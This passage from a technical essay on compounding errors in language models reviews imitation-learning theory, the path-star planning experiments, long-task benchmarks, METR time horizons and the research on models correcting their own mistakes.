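The bound on the squared distance doesn't depend on the length of the texts. For example, a network with a million parameters of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 million. After training on a billion texts, the squared distance is at most about 0.022, whether the texts have ten tokens or ten thousand. The model's average score is then at most 15 percentage points below that of human text.

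The losses on a text's tokens add up to −log of the probability the model assigns to the whole text, so training on one token at a time fits the distribution of whole texts. Longer texts also contain more tokens to learn from.

The proof for a deterministic expert also shows how the extra factor of T disappears. Foster and colleagues consider the chance that the model and the expert disagree at least once during a run. This chance is the same whether the model or the expert chooses the actions, because both make the same choices until they first disagree. It is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, so training limits it directly. As runs get longer, mistakes must become rarer per step or be concentrated in a few runs. In either case, the error rate after a correct start can't stay above a fixed positive level, as it would have to for the chance of an error-free run to fall exponentially.

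The guarantee requires the logarithmic loss. It also requires the same parameters at every position, because ln M would otherwise grow with length. Language models meet both conditions. The score for a whole text must also have a fixed maximum. If each token can earn a point, the possible loss grows with length again, although for a deterministic expert it grows in proportion to T rather than T². The theorem also assumes that texts are the same length in training and in use, so it doesn't cover a model that writes far longer texts than it trained on.

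The bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful about a large language model. The squared distance can never exceed 2, so the bound is informative only when it falls below 2. For a network with 100 billion 16-bit parameters, that would take over a trillion training texts. Training sets contain trillions of tokens but far fewer texts. The theorem still shows that training on next-token prediction doesn't inevitably make errors grow with length.

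Foster and colleagues also ran experiments in which an imitator learned from an expert network of the same design, so it could in principle reproduce the expert's behaviour. They varied the length from 50 to 500 steps in two of the tasks, a simulated figure walking and the Atari game Beamrider. As length increased, the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert stayed about the same in the walking task and shrank slightly in Beamrider. It grew slightly with length in a simple driving task.

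The least encouraging result came from the only task that involved writing, in which a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Its shortfall clearly grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since longer bracket sequences require a more complicated expert, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that errors can grow with length under a "length-free" bound if longer texts are harder to learn.

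### When the true distribution is out of reach

The least realistic condition is that the class contains the true distribution. A finite network is unlikely to reproduce exactly how millions of people write, especially since what they write depends on things that aren't in the text.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without this condition. A method that picks a model from the class can't do better than the model closest to the true distribution. Given unlimited data, the model that training picks can have a squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution up to C times that of the closest model, where C is the approximation factor.

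For ordinary next-token prediction, C can grow in proportion to length because the logarithmic loss heavily penalizes very low probabilities. Suppose model A matches human text except on one text in 10,000, where it gives every token a tenth of the probability it should. If that text has T tokens, the error adds T·ln 10 to its loss, so A's average penalty over all texts is about 0.002 for texts of 10 tokens and 0.23 for texts of 1,000. Model B is slightly wrong on every text and has an average penalty of 0.1 at both lengths. Training would favor A for the short texts and B for the long ones, even though A is wrong on only one text in 10,000 at both lengths.

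Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every model in the class gives each token at least 1/W of its true probability, then C is at most proportional to T·ln W for a fixed level of confidence. Without this lower bound, C can be infinite. They also construct a case with well-behaved probabilities in which the best model's squared distance is at most a small ε², while the trained model's grows like ε²T until it reaches a constant.

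Changing the loss function wouldn't remove the problem in general. Rohatgi and colleagues study methods that fit the positions in order, each using only the true probabilities up to the current position and its own earlier choices. For every length T, they construct a class of models for which every such method has an approximation factor at least proportional to T on some true distribution.

This theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds. The proof uses a class of models with separate parameters for every position, unlike a language model. The best model's squared distance in the proof is only 2^−T, which is about 10^−30 for 100 tokens, so even a hundredfold increase would be unnoticeable. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a stronger example as an open problem. The result for the ordinary logarithmic loss is more worrying because the distance there can become large.

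The growth is avoidable in principle. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator compares models by the probabilities they give to whole texts, and limits how much any one text can affect the comparison. In the example above, A's few terrible texts would no longer outweigh its accuracy on all the others. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this method keeps C below a constant at every length. However, the method has to find the model that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for a large class of models.

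They also give evidence that no fast method can do nearly as well. They prove that, for simple models that compute each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce C to a constant or close to it. The proof assumes that a standard problem in cryptography is hard: finding a hidden pattern of odd and even sums when some of the data are wrong. A factor such as the square root of T might still be achievable. When there are only two possible tokens, learning in blocks of K tokens reduces the factor to about T/K, but the required computation rises steeply with K.

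Even a factor proportional to length is much milder than exponential decay. Suppose the best model has a squared distance of one in a million, and C equals T. At 1,000 tokens the squared distance is one in a thousand, so the average score falls by at most about 3 percentage points. Nobody knows the best model's squared distance for a real language model, and it could also grow with length. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether their measure of the gap is meaningful for language models. If the gap is small in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure, ordinary next-token prediction has a guarantee that doesn't depend on length.

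### Different from human text, but correct

In the mathematical argument from LessWrong, long outputs drift away from human text because small differences at each token add up, even if none of them is an error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence over whole texts is exactly the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the texts the model writes.

Suppose people choose "big" and "large" equally often, and a model chooses "big" 60 per cent of the time. Each choice contributes about 0.02 to the divergence. After 1,000 such choices, a typical text from the model is over 500 million times more probable under the model than under the human distribution. A statistician could easily tell that the model wrote the text, even though none of the word choices would be wrong.

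A model can diverge from human text by being more accurate than people. Suppose people answer 100 easy questions and get each one wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently. Then about 99.4 per cent of their answer sheets contain at least one error. A model that always answers correctly would produce a sheet that almost no person produces, so the two distributions would hardly overlap. The measure used in the doom argument would therefore count the model as badly wrong, even though all its answers are correct.

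Rohatgi and colleagues state that, across all ways of scoring texts from 0 to 1, the largest possible shortfall equals the total variation distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions. A small distance therefore guarantees a small shortfall on every such score, including one for factual accuracy, but a large distance guarantees only a large shortfall on some score, which might be based on how often the word "big" appears.

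The divergence argument therefore also depends on the premise that the model's departures from human text tend to be mistakes. That may be true when the model copies a long calculation, where almost any change is a mistake. It is much less plausible when the model writes an essay, since an essay can be good in very many ways.

### A failure in training itself

Both the driving example and the formula assume that the model predicts well as long as the preceding text is correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan found a task where this assumption fails. They gave models a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central point. Each point has a number. The model receives the connections in shuffled order, along with the numbers of the centre and of a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

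The easy solution is to start at the goal and work backwards, since every point has only one neighbour nearer the centre. The model can then write the path in the required order. Working forwards from the centre is harder, because the model must choose among all the arms at the first step.

Teacher forcing hides this easy solution. When the model predicts the third point on the path, its input already contains the correct second point, so it only needs to find that point in the list and copy its neighbour. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. The trick works for every point except the first one after the centre.

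Once the model has learned the trick, it can learn to plan only from that first point. The point provides little training signal, because it is right only if every stage of the backward search is right. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five stages, the model would have to find one correct combination out of 100,000, with no sign that it was getting closer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on up to 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. They used transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models, and Mamba, a different design. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path only about as often as if they had picked an arm at random, which is about 50 per cent of the time with two arms and 20 per cent with five.

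To check the explanation, the researchers supplied a random first step and let the models continue. On nearly all the graph shapes, the models almost always followed the arm that step was on, even when it led away from the goal, so they had learned to follow an arm without learning which one to choose.

The errors in this experiment don't grow with length. Almost all the risk is in the first choice, and a longer arm adds only easy steps. In the earlier notation, e₁ is about 1 − 1/d for a graph with d arms, and the later e_t are close to zero. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) calls the consequence exposure bias, where a mistake on the hard token can lead to a cascade of further errors. That description is a little misleading for this task, because the model correctly follows whichever arm it chose, and the later steps are wrong only because the first one was.

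Two of Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments support their explanation. When they trained models to give the path in reverse order, from the goal to the centre, even models trained from scratch could solve the task. They also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the correct answer in the input with dummy tokens, so the model must predict the whole path from the graph alone. This was too hard for the models to learn on most graphs, but on some of the easier ones they learned it and solved new graphs too. A follow-up, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), also notes that the teacherless method was inconsistent, but treats its successes as further evidence against teacher forcing.

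The success with reversed paths also limits what the experiment shows about auto-regressive models. The model trained on reversed paths still generates one token at a time and learns by next-token prediction, but its training text presents the steps in an order it can learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that similar failures affect story-writing, where an author may need to plan the ending before writing the beginning, but they haven't tested this.

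They also argue that no program wrapped around the model could recover a good plan, because the model hasn't learned one. A checker could still reject paths that miss the goal and have the model try again. If the model guessed randomly among five arms, this would take five attempts on average. Retrying would be hopeless in a task with millions of possible first steps.

### Training on the model's own text

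One remedy for the drifting car is to train the program on the situations its own driving gets it into. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon developed this idea in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), and used it to teach programs to steer a car in a 3D racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. Their method, DAgger, runs the current program, records the situations it encounters, asks an expert for the right action in each one, and trains again with these examples added. If the car drifts towards the verge, the training data will then include examples of how to steer back. Razied's proposed dataset of corrected model mistakes would do the same for text.

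The benefit depends on how much harm one mistake does. Let μ be the most harm a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the program's average error rate is ε′ in the situations its own driving leads to, it does at most με′T more harm than the expert would. This bound is proportional to the length T when μ is a small constant, as with a slight drift on an empty road. If one mistake can send the car off a cliff, μ can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

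Foster and colleagues prove that if the model class contains the expert's behaviour and every step uses the same parameters, consulting the expert during training can't in general improve how error depends on length. It can still help in other ways, as in a two-step task they describe, where the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A program that learns only from recordings of the expert has to learn the pattern, while one that can consult the expert can learn the correction instead, which takes far fewer examples.

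When the expert's behaviour is outside the class, the linear barrier that Rohatgi and colleagues found also applies to some interactive methods. The researchers leave open whether other interactive methods could avoid it.

Reinforcement learning removes the need for an expert to correct every text. The model trains on answers it wrote, so the contexts in training include its own mistakes. An answer that goes wrong and then recovers can earn a high score, whereas next-token prediction rewards such recoveries only if they appear in the training text. The model also no longer has to match the distribution of human text, so the theorems on imitation don't establish how its errors grow with length.

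This kind of training gives one score to an answer of several thousand tokens, so it doesn't show which token caused a failure. The model also gets practice only with the mistakes it makes on the training questions, so it may still handle other mistakes badly.

The star-shaped graphs show why the model's own text may not be enough. A model that guesses among five arms would earn a reward about one time in five. The reward would show which first step was right for that graph, but ordinary training already provides that information. But if the model could write intermediate steps before its answer, it might occasionally trace the path backwards from the goal. Those attempts would succeed much more often than guesses, so reinforcement learning could make this backward tracing more common.

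## What do measurements of long tasks show?

The theorems allow a model's error rate to fall, stay level or rise over a long answer, so researchers have to measure it. An early attempt, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023), reported that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time and almost always failed with longer numbers.

Those results are now mostly of historical interest, since they predate reasoning models. They are also hard to interpret. The compounding-error formula describes slips in carrying out steps, but a model that gets a long multiplication wrong may instead lack the method or have planned the steps badly.

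### A task that needs no planning

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to isolate slips by supplying both the plan and the knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total, and state the new total without a chain of thought.

The researchers tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1 per cent per turn, it would take 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. Reaching that point in 15 turns would require a constant rate of about 4.5 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with nearly perfect accuracy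 on the first turn.

The error rate rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't make every later turn count as wrong, but accuracy per turn still declined.

Models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. Their accuracy fell slowly when they kept a running total of numbers they were given, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty seems to come from keeping track of the total while doing something else.

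A few of the failures were errors in formatting rather than arithmetic. They occurred in roughly one sample in ten, and more often for Qwen3-8B, which sometimes wrote out the sum in the space reserved for the total. This counted as an error because the experiment prohibited written working.

Larger models lasted for more turns, even though they had little or no advantage on the first turn. The horizon-length formula predicts this.

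### Long context or earlier mistakes?

Accuracy per turn might decline because the context gets longer, or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Any decline since the first turn had to come from length if every earlier answer was correct, and any further decline as the researchers added errors was due to those errors.

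Even with a flawless record, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, but this loss shrank as models got larger. It almost disappeared in three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B). Errors in the record reduced accuracy further, and even the largest models made more mistakes when their context contained more mistakes. This is the self-conditioning expected from the exposure-bias argument.

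Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is an unwelcome side effect of a useful ability. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt because they continue a text in keeping with what came before. After a series of wrong totals, the most fitting continuation may be another wrong total.

LeCun's formula gives the chance of a flawless answer, which depends only on the error rates when every earlier step is correct, so self-conditioning can't change it. For the largest models, those rates rose very little over 100 turns, so a constant e is a fair approximation over that range. After the first mistake, self-conditioning makes the rest of the answer worse than a constant error rate would.

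The result was different when the researchers repeated the test on Qwen3 reasoning models with "thinking" mode switched on. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the proportion of errors in the record, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reinforcement learning might explain this, since it trains a model to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another possible explanation is that the software deleted each turn's chain of thought before the next turn began, so the model thought about every turn afresh. The researchers read the chains of thought and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. The reasoning models therefore seem to have ignored their old mistakes rather than found and corrected them.

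Simpler remedies did less well. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove self-conditioning, although the researchers warn that it is hard to plant errors in a chain of thought without making it contradict itself. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped the Gemma3 models in the early turns, but the extra text used up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better. That is easy in this task because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but most long tasks have no such summary.

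Self-conditioning may also occur outside controlled experiments. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in a series of actions. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. These are rough estimates, because it is often unclear which step in a task was wrong.

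### How many steps fit into one answer?

In another version of the running-sum task, the model received all the words at once and had to give only the final total. The researchers searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. The right-hand column below gives the constant error rate per step that would produce each length.

| Model | Steps in one answer at 80% success | Equivalent constant error rate |
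|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without chain of thought | fewer than 4 | more than 1 in 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | more than 100 | less than 1 in 440 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 1 in 9,800 |

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, so the first two rows show how much written reasoning can help. The researchers also sampled many short answers from an ordinary model and took a majority vote, using the same total number of tokens as a chain of thought. This helped only slightly. Separate short answers can't build on one another the way the steps in a long chain can.

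The error rates in the table include only mistakes that the model did not correct. A model that adds wrongly but fixes the sum in its chain of thought is scored as correct. GPT-5 might therefore have made only one mistake in every 9,800 steps, or it might have made many more and corrected the rest.

Sinha and colleagues also tested models on a task closer to the multiplication in *Faith and Fate*: multiplying a chain of matrices, each a two-by-two grid of whole numbers from −9 to 9. Even the biggest models failed to multiply two matrices without a chain of thought, but they could multiply considerably more when they used one. Models can now do much more multi-step arithmetic than in 2023 if they can write out their working.

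### Is the decline exponential?

*LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares the measured decay in accuracy with the decay that a constant error rate would produce. Its benchmark has six tasks in which a model follows a fixed procedure and writes out the result in roughly 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. In Path Traversal, the model traces a route through a list of cities that each have only one onward connection. In another task, it follows a story in which people move objects between rooms, and records at each step where one character believes an object is. An answer to either task counts as correct only if every entry is right.

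If each entry had the same chance of being wrong, the logarithm of accuracy would fall in a straight line as answers got longer. Ye and colleagues drew such lines from the scores on shorter answers and extended them to longer ones. The models generally did worse than the lines predicted, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the two tasks just described.

The published scores allow a similar check. The table shows the accuracy that a constant error rate would produce at the average length of the longest answers, calculated from each model's accuracy at the middle length.

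| Model and task | Accuracy at the middle length | Predicted for the longest answers | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tracking beliefs | 77% | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, Path Traversal | 77% | 47% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, tracking beliefs | 71% | 26% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Path Traversal | 96% | 89% | 81% |

Each score is based on 100 problems, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but GPT-4o's gap in tracking beliefs is far too large for chance to explain.

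A mixture of easy and hard problems would make the decline shallower than exponential, so a steeper decline suggests that either the error rate rises within an answer or problems with longer answers are harder at every step. To find out which, Ye and colleagues divided the longest answers into four equal parts and tested the models on each part after giving them the correct text of all the earlier parts. The models still did worse on the later parts. Their own mistakes can't have caused this, since there were none in the context, so the error rate after correct text rises over the course of an answer. That error rate is e_t in the exact version of LeCun's formula, and assuming a constant e was too optimistic for these models.

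The benchmark mostly covers models from 2024. GPT-4o averaged 95 per cent across the tasks at the shortest length and 38 per cent at the longest. Four of the 23 models tested were reasoning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the two larger ones did better on average than most ordinary models of similar size. Team members who hadn't prepared the problems attempted 35 of the longest number puzzles and 35 of the longest travel plans. They solved all the puzzles and 91 per cent of the plans, while the better of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on each task solved 69 per cent of the puzzles and 40 per cent of the plans.

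### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple drew a much stronger conclusion from failures on long tasks. They gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and found that the models eventually failed as the puzzles got larger.

Some critics replied that the models had run out of output tokens. The Tower of Hanoi with twelve discs takes 4,095 moves. If each move takes ten tokens, the solution takes about 41,000 tokens, not counting any reasoning. For comparison, Sinha and colleagues limited reasoning models to 32,000 tokens per turn. A model that reaches such a limit scores zero even if it has made no mistakes.

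*LongProc* shows how much an output limit can distort a comparison between models. One of its tasks is Countdown, a game of combining four numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-32B solved 55 per cent of the longest problems, and a reasoning model derived from it solved 51 per cent. But the reasoning model finished only 52 per cent of its answers within the limit of 16,000 tokens. Of the answers it finished, 98 per cent were correct, compared with 71 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B.

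The 98 per cent overstates the model's ability, because a model is more likely to finish the problems it finds easy. Output limits also do not account for every failure. On the longest travel plans, 39 per cent of the answers the same reasoning model finished were wrong. Still, the main problem in Countdown was that the model wrote too much. Someone who saw only the overall scores would conclude that training a model to reason had made it slightly worse at the game.

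Another reply, from Sinha and colleagues, is that the models in Apple's experiments evidently knew the correct plan, since they began by following it for many steps, but failed to execute it because more steps gave them more chances to slip. The running-sum task gives this some support, since models failed at it even when given the whole plan. That result shows that poor execution alone can cause a collapse on long tasks, but not that it caused the collapse on Apple's puzzles, where the models had to work out the moves themselves.

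The two diagnoses correspond to different claims by LeCun. If the models knew the plan but slipped while carrying it out, their failures are an example of compounding error. If they couldn't work out the plan, their failures are relevant to his claim that language models don't really reason. A single curve of success against puzzle size isn't enough to tell which diagnosis is right.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

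Software engineering tasks aren't divided into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their length by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They ran AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and fitted a curve to each agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, had a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50 per cent success and 15 minutes at 80 per cent.

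The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation for these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50 per cent time horizon. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. It explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work by carrying on. If it has a 50 per cent chance of getting through Monday's tasks, it has only a 25 per cent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

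The proposal also predicts the horizon at other success rates. The 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio at 80 per cent was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He found that his curves fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

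People's success rates fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would leave them with about 6 per cent at twelve hours, but they still completed more than 20 per cent. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier errors. He also noted that the data mixed people of different abilities, which would slow the overall decline even if each person had a constant failure rate.

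In February 2026, he withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, discussed new fits of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The number λ sets the overall time scale, and k determines whether the failure rate falls (k below 1), stays constant (k equal to 1) or rises (k above 1) as the task goes on. The best-fitting k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, with most values around 0.6. The value for people was 0.37.

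A constant failure rate and a Weibull curve give similar results near the 50 per cent horizon but very different ones far from it. If an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of one hour, a constant rate gives it a 6 per cent chance of success on a four-hour task, whereas a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives it 20 per cent. For 99 per cent reliability, a constant rate allows tasks of about 52 seconds, and the Weibull curve only about 3 seconds. The 99 per cent figures are extrapolations. Ord points out that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99 per cent horizon about twenty times as long, so horizons at high reliability are very uncertain.

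### What several runs of the same task can add

A declining failure rate would count against LeCun's argument, because the chance of success would fall more slowly than exponentially. However, METR's curves compare different tasks and don't track the failure rate within any one of them. If some tasks have a higher failure rate per minute than others, the combined curve will flatten even if the rate within each task is constant, as it did with the mixture of easy and hard questions. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

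*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a single curve isn't enough to tell whether failure rates stay constant or rise during a task. If the 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates would produce exactly METR's type of curve, but a mixture with rising rates could produce it too. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, which meets this condition. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same curve.

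Running an agent on the same task more than once helps test whether its failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, the agent should succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind, because the total risk is the same. If failures become rarer as a task goes on, the two short attempts are riskier, because each includes the early period when failures are most frequent. If failures become more frequent, the single long attempt is riskier.

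Zhao found no sign in METR's data that failures become rarer as a task goes on. For the five most capable models in the older of two data sets, the results suggested that the failure rate rises. In the newer set, nine of the ten most capable models showed the same pattern in the main analysis. But none of them did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, leaving out those whose length METR had estimated.

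Even the stronger results depend on assumptions that researchers can't test with the data, such as that long tasks have the same mix of risky and safe kinds as short ones. If long tasks are harder per minute, the calculated failure rate will rise even if nothing changes while the agent works. Zhao's paper is also a single-author preprint, and Zhao states in it that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafted the text. The paper gives good reason to doubt that failure rates fall within a task, but the evidence that they rise is stronger in the running-sum task and *LongProc*, where researchers could observe individual steps.

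### Why longer horizons don't settle the argument

Time horizons have grown from minutes to hours since the debate began. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the 50 per cent horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this figure does not show how far the horizon exceeds 16 hours.

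Horizons at 80 per cent success are much shorter than those at 50 per cent, but have grown at about the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found that they doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50 per cent horizons. The gap may be wider for some newer models, since Ord noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had an impressive 50 per cent horizon but only an average result at 80 per cent. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80 per cent horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, because some tasks are much harder than their length suggests. Moss also fitted four different growth curves to METR's data and found that they matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

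It might seem that such growth refutes the compounding-error formula, but it doesn't. Suppose a model slips with probability e at each step, and immediately repairs a fraction q of its slips. Its chance of still being on course after n steps is then

P(correct) = (1 − e(1 − q))ⁿ

The curve depends only on e(1 − q), the rate of slips that the model doesn't repair. To lengthen the horizon from 60 to 320 minutes, this rate has to fall by about 81 per cent. The success rate at every length would be the same whether the newer model slipped 81 per cent less often and repaired nothing, or slipped as often as before and repaired 81 per cent of its slips. A defender of LeCun could therefore accept all of METR's figures and attribute the longer horizon to a smaller e, which LeCun has always said training can achieve.

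The growth in horizons does weaken the practical conclusion that LeCun drew from the formula. If failure rates were constant, GPT-4's horizon would imply an 18 per cent chance of failure per minute of human work, and a 16-hour horizon would imply about 0.07 per cent. Developers achieved this reduction of more than 250-fold with models that still generate text token by token. The chance of success may still fall exponentially, but over working days instead of minutes, at least on the kinds of task METR uses. Those tasks all have automatic scoring, and Kwa and colleagues observed that agents still struggled in messier settings without clear feedback.

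Kwa and colleagues also looked for signs of recovery in 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 failed runs by a later model. They found that the later model was much better at adapting after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. This suggests that some of the growth comes from recovery. But they sampled only failures, which excludes any run where the agent made a mistake, repaired it and finished the task.

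## Can a model recover from its own errors?

A language model can recover from an error in three ways. It may correct the mistake later in the same text. A separate program, such as a proof checker, may reject a bad step and make the model try again. Or a program may collect several attempts at a step and keep the most common answer. All three have worked in experiments, but under different conditions.

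### Recognising a mistake without correcting it

Language models in 2023 rarely corrected their own errors, even when they seemed able to identify them. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without intermediate steps. The questions were about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of twelve flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and gave their reasons afterwards, so if the first word was wrong, the reasons had to be wrong too. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

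The researchers then asked the same model about its false claims in a new conversation, for instance whether 13 is a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for cases where a model's first mistake leads to a second, consistent with the first, that the model could otherwise have avoided. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) suggests that false text in the context strengthens the model's association with the false answer.

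ChatGPT answered only 40 per cent of the original questions correctly, and GPT-4 only 17 per cent. These low scores partly reflect the design, because all the questions of one type had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to answer "No" to questions about primes would score badly on them. The recognition rates have a similar weakness, since a model that tended to reject any claim would have scored well.

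Many of the errors came from answering before reasoning. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models made no errors on the senator questions and erred on at most 10 per cent of the prime questions and at most 30 per cent of the flight questions. But snowballing still occurred. In about 95 per cent of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which a wrong answer is followed by an apology and the right answer, which is close to the dataset Razied described on LessWrong.

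An approach that needs fewer resources is to ask the model to check its work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. It also repeated earlier experiments in which a program stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

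| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The gains in the last column depend on already knowing the correct answer. Without it, the models did worse after reviewing their answers. GPT-4 was tested on 200 questions per set, so some of its smaller losses could be chance, but GPT-3.5's drop on the multiple-choice questions is too large to be chance.

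Reviewing hurts because it can also spoil right answers. Suppose a model is right with probability a, a review fixes a wrong answer with probability r, and it spoils a right one with probability b. The review helps only if (1 − a)·r exceeds a·b, which is harder to achieve the more accurate the model is. GPT-4 scores 95.5 per cent on GSM8K, or about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so a review must be more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

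This also explains why GPT-4 rejected most of its false claims in one experiment but failed to correct itself in the other. Zhang and colleagues had already found the false claim and asked GPT-4 about it separately. When the model reviews its own answer, it has to find any mistake itself and leave correct answers unchanged.

### What training on corrected mistakes changed

Reinforcement learning can encourage self-correction because it can reward an answer that goes wrong and then recovers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and then R1, whose output is more readable. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, R1-Zero learned without worked examples from people. Fixed rules set its rewards by checking, for example, whether the final answer matched the known one or whether a program ran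 correctly.

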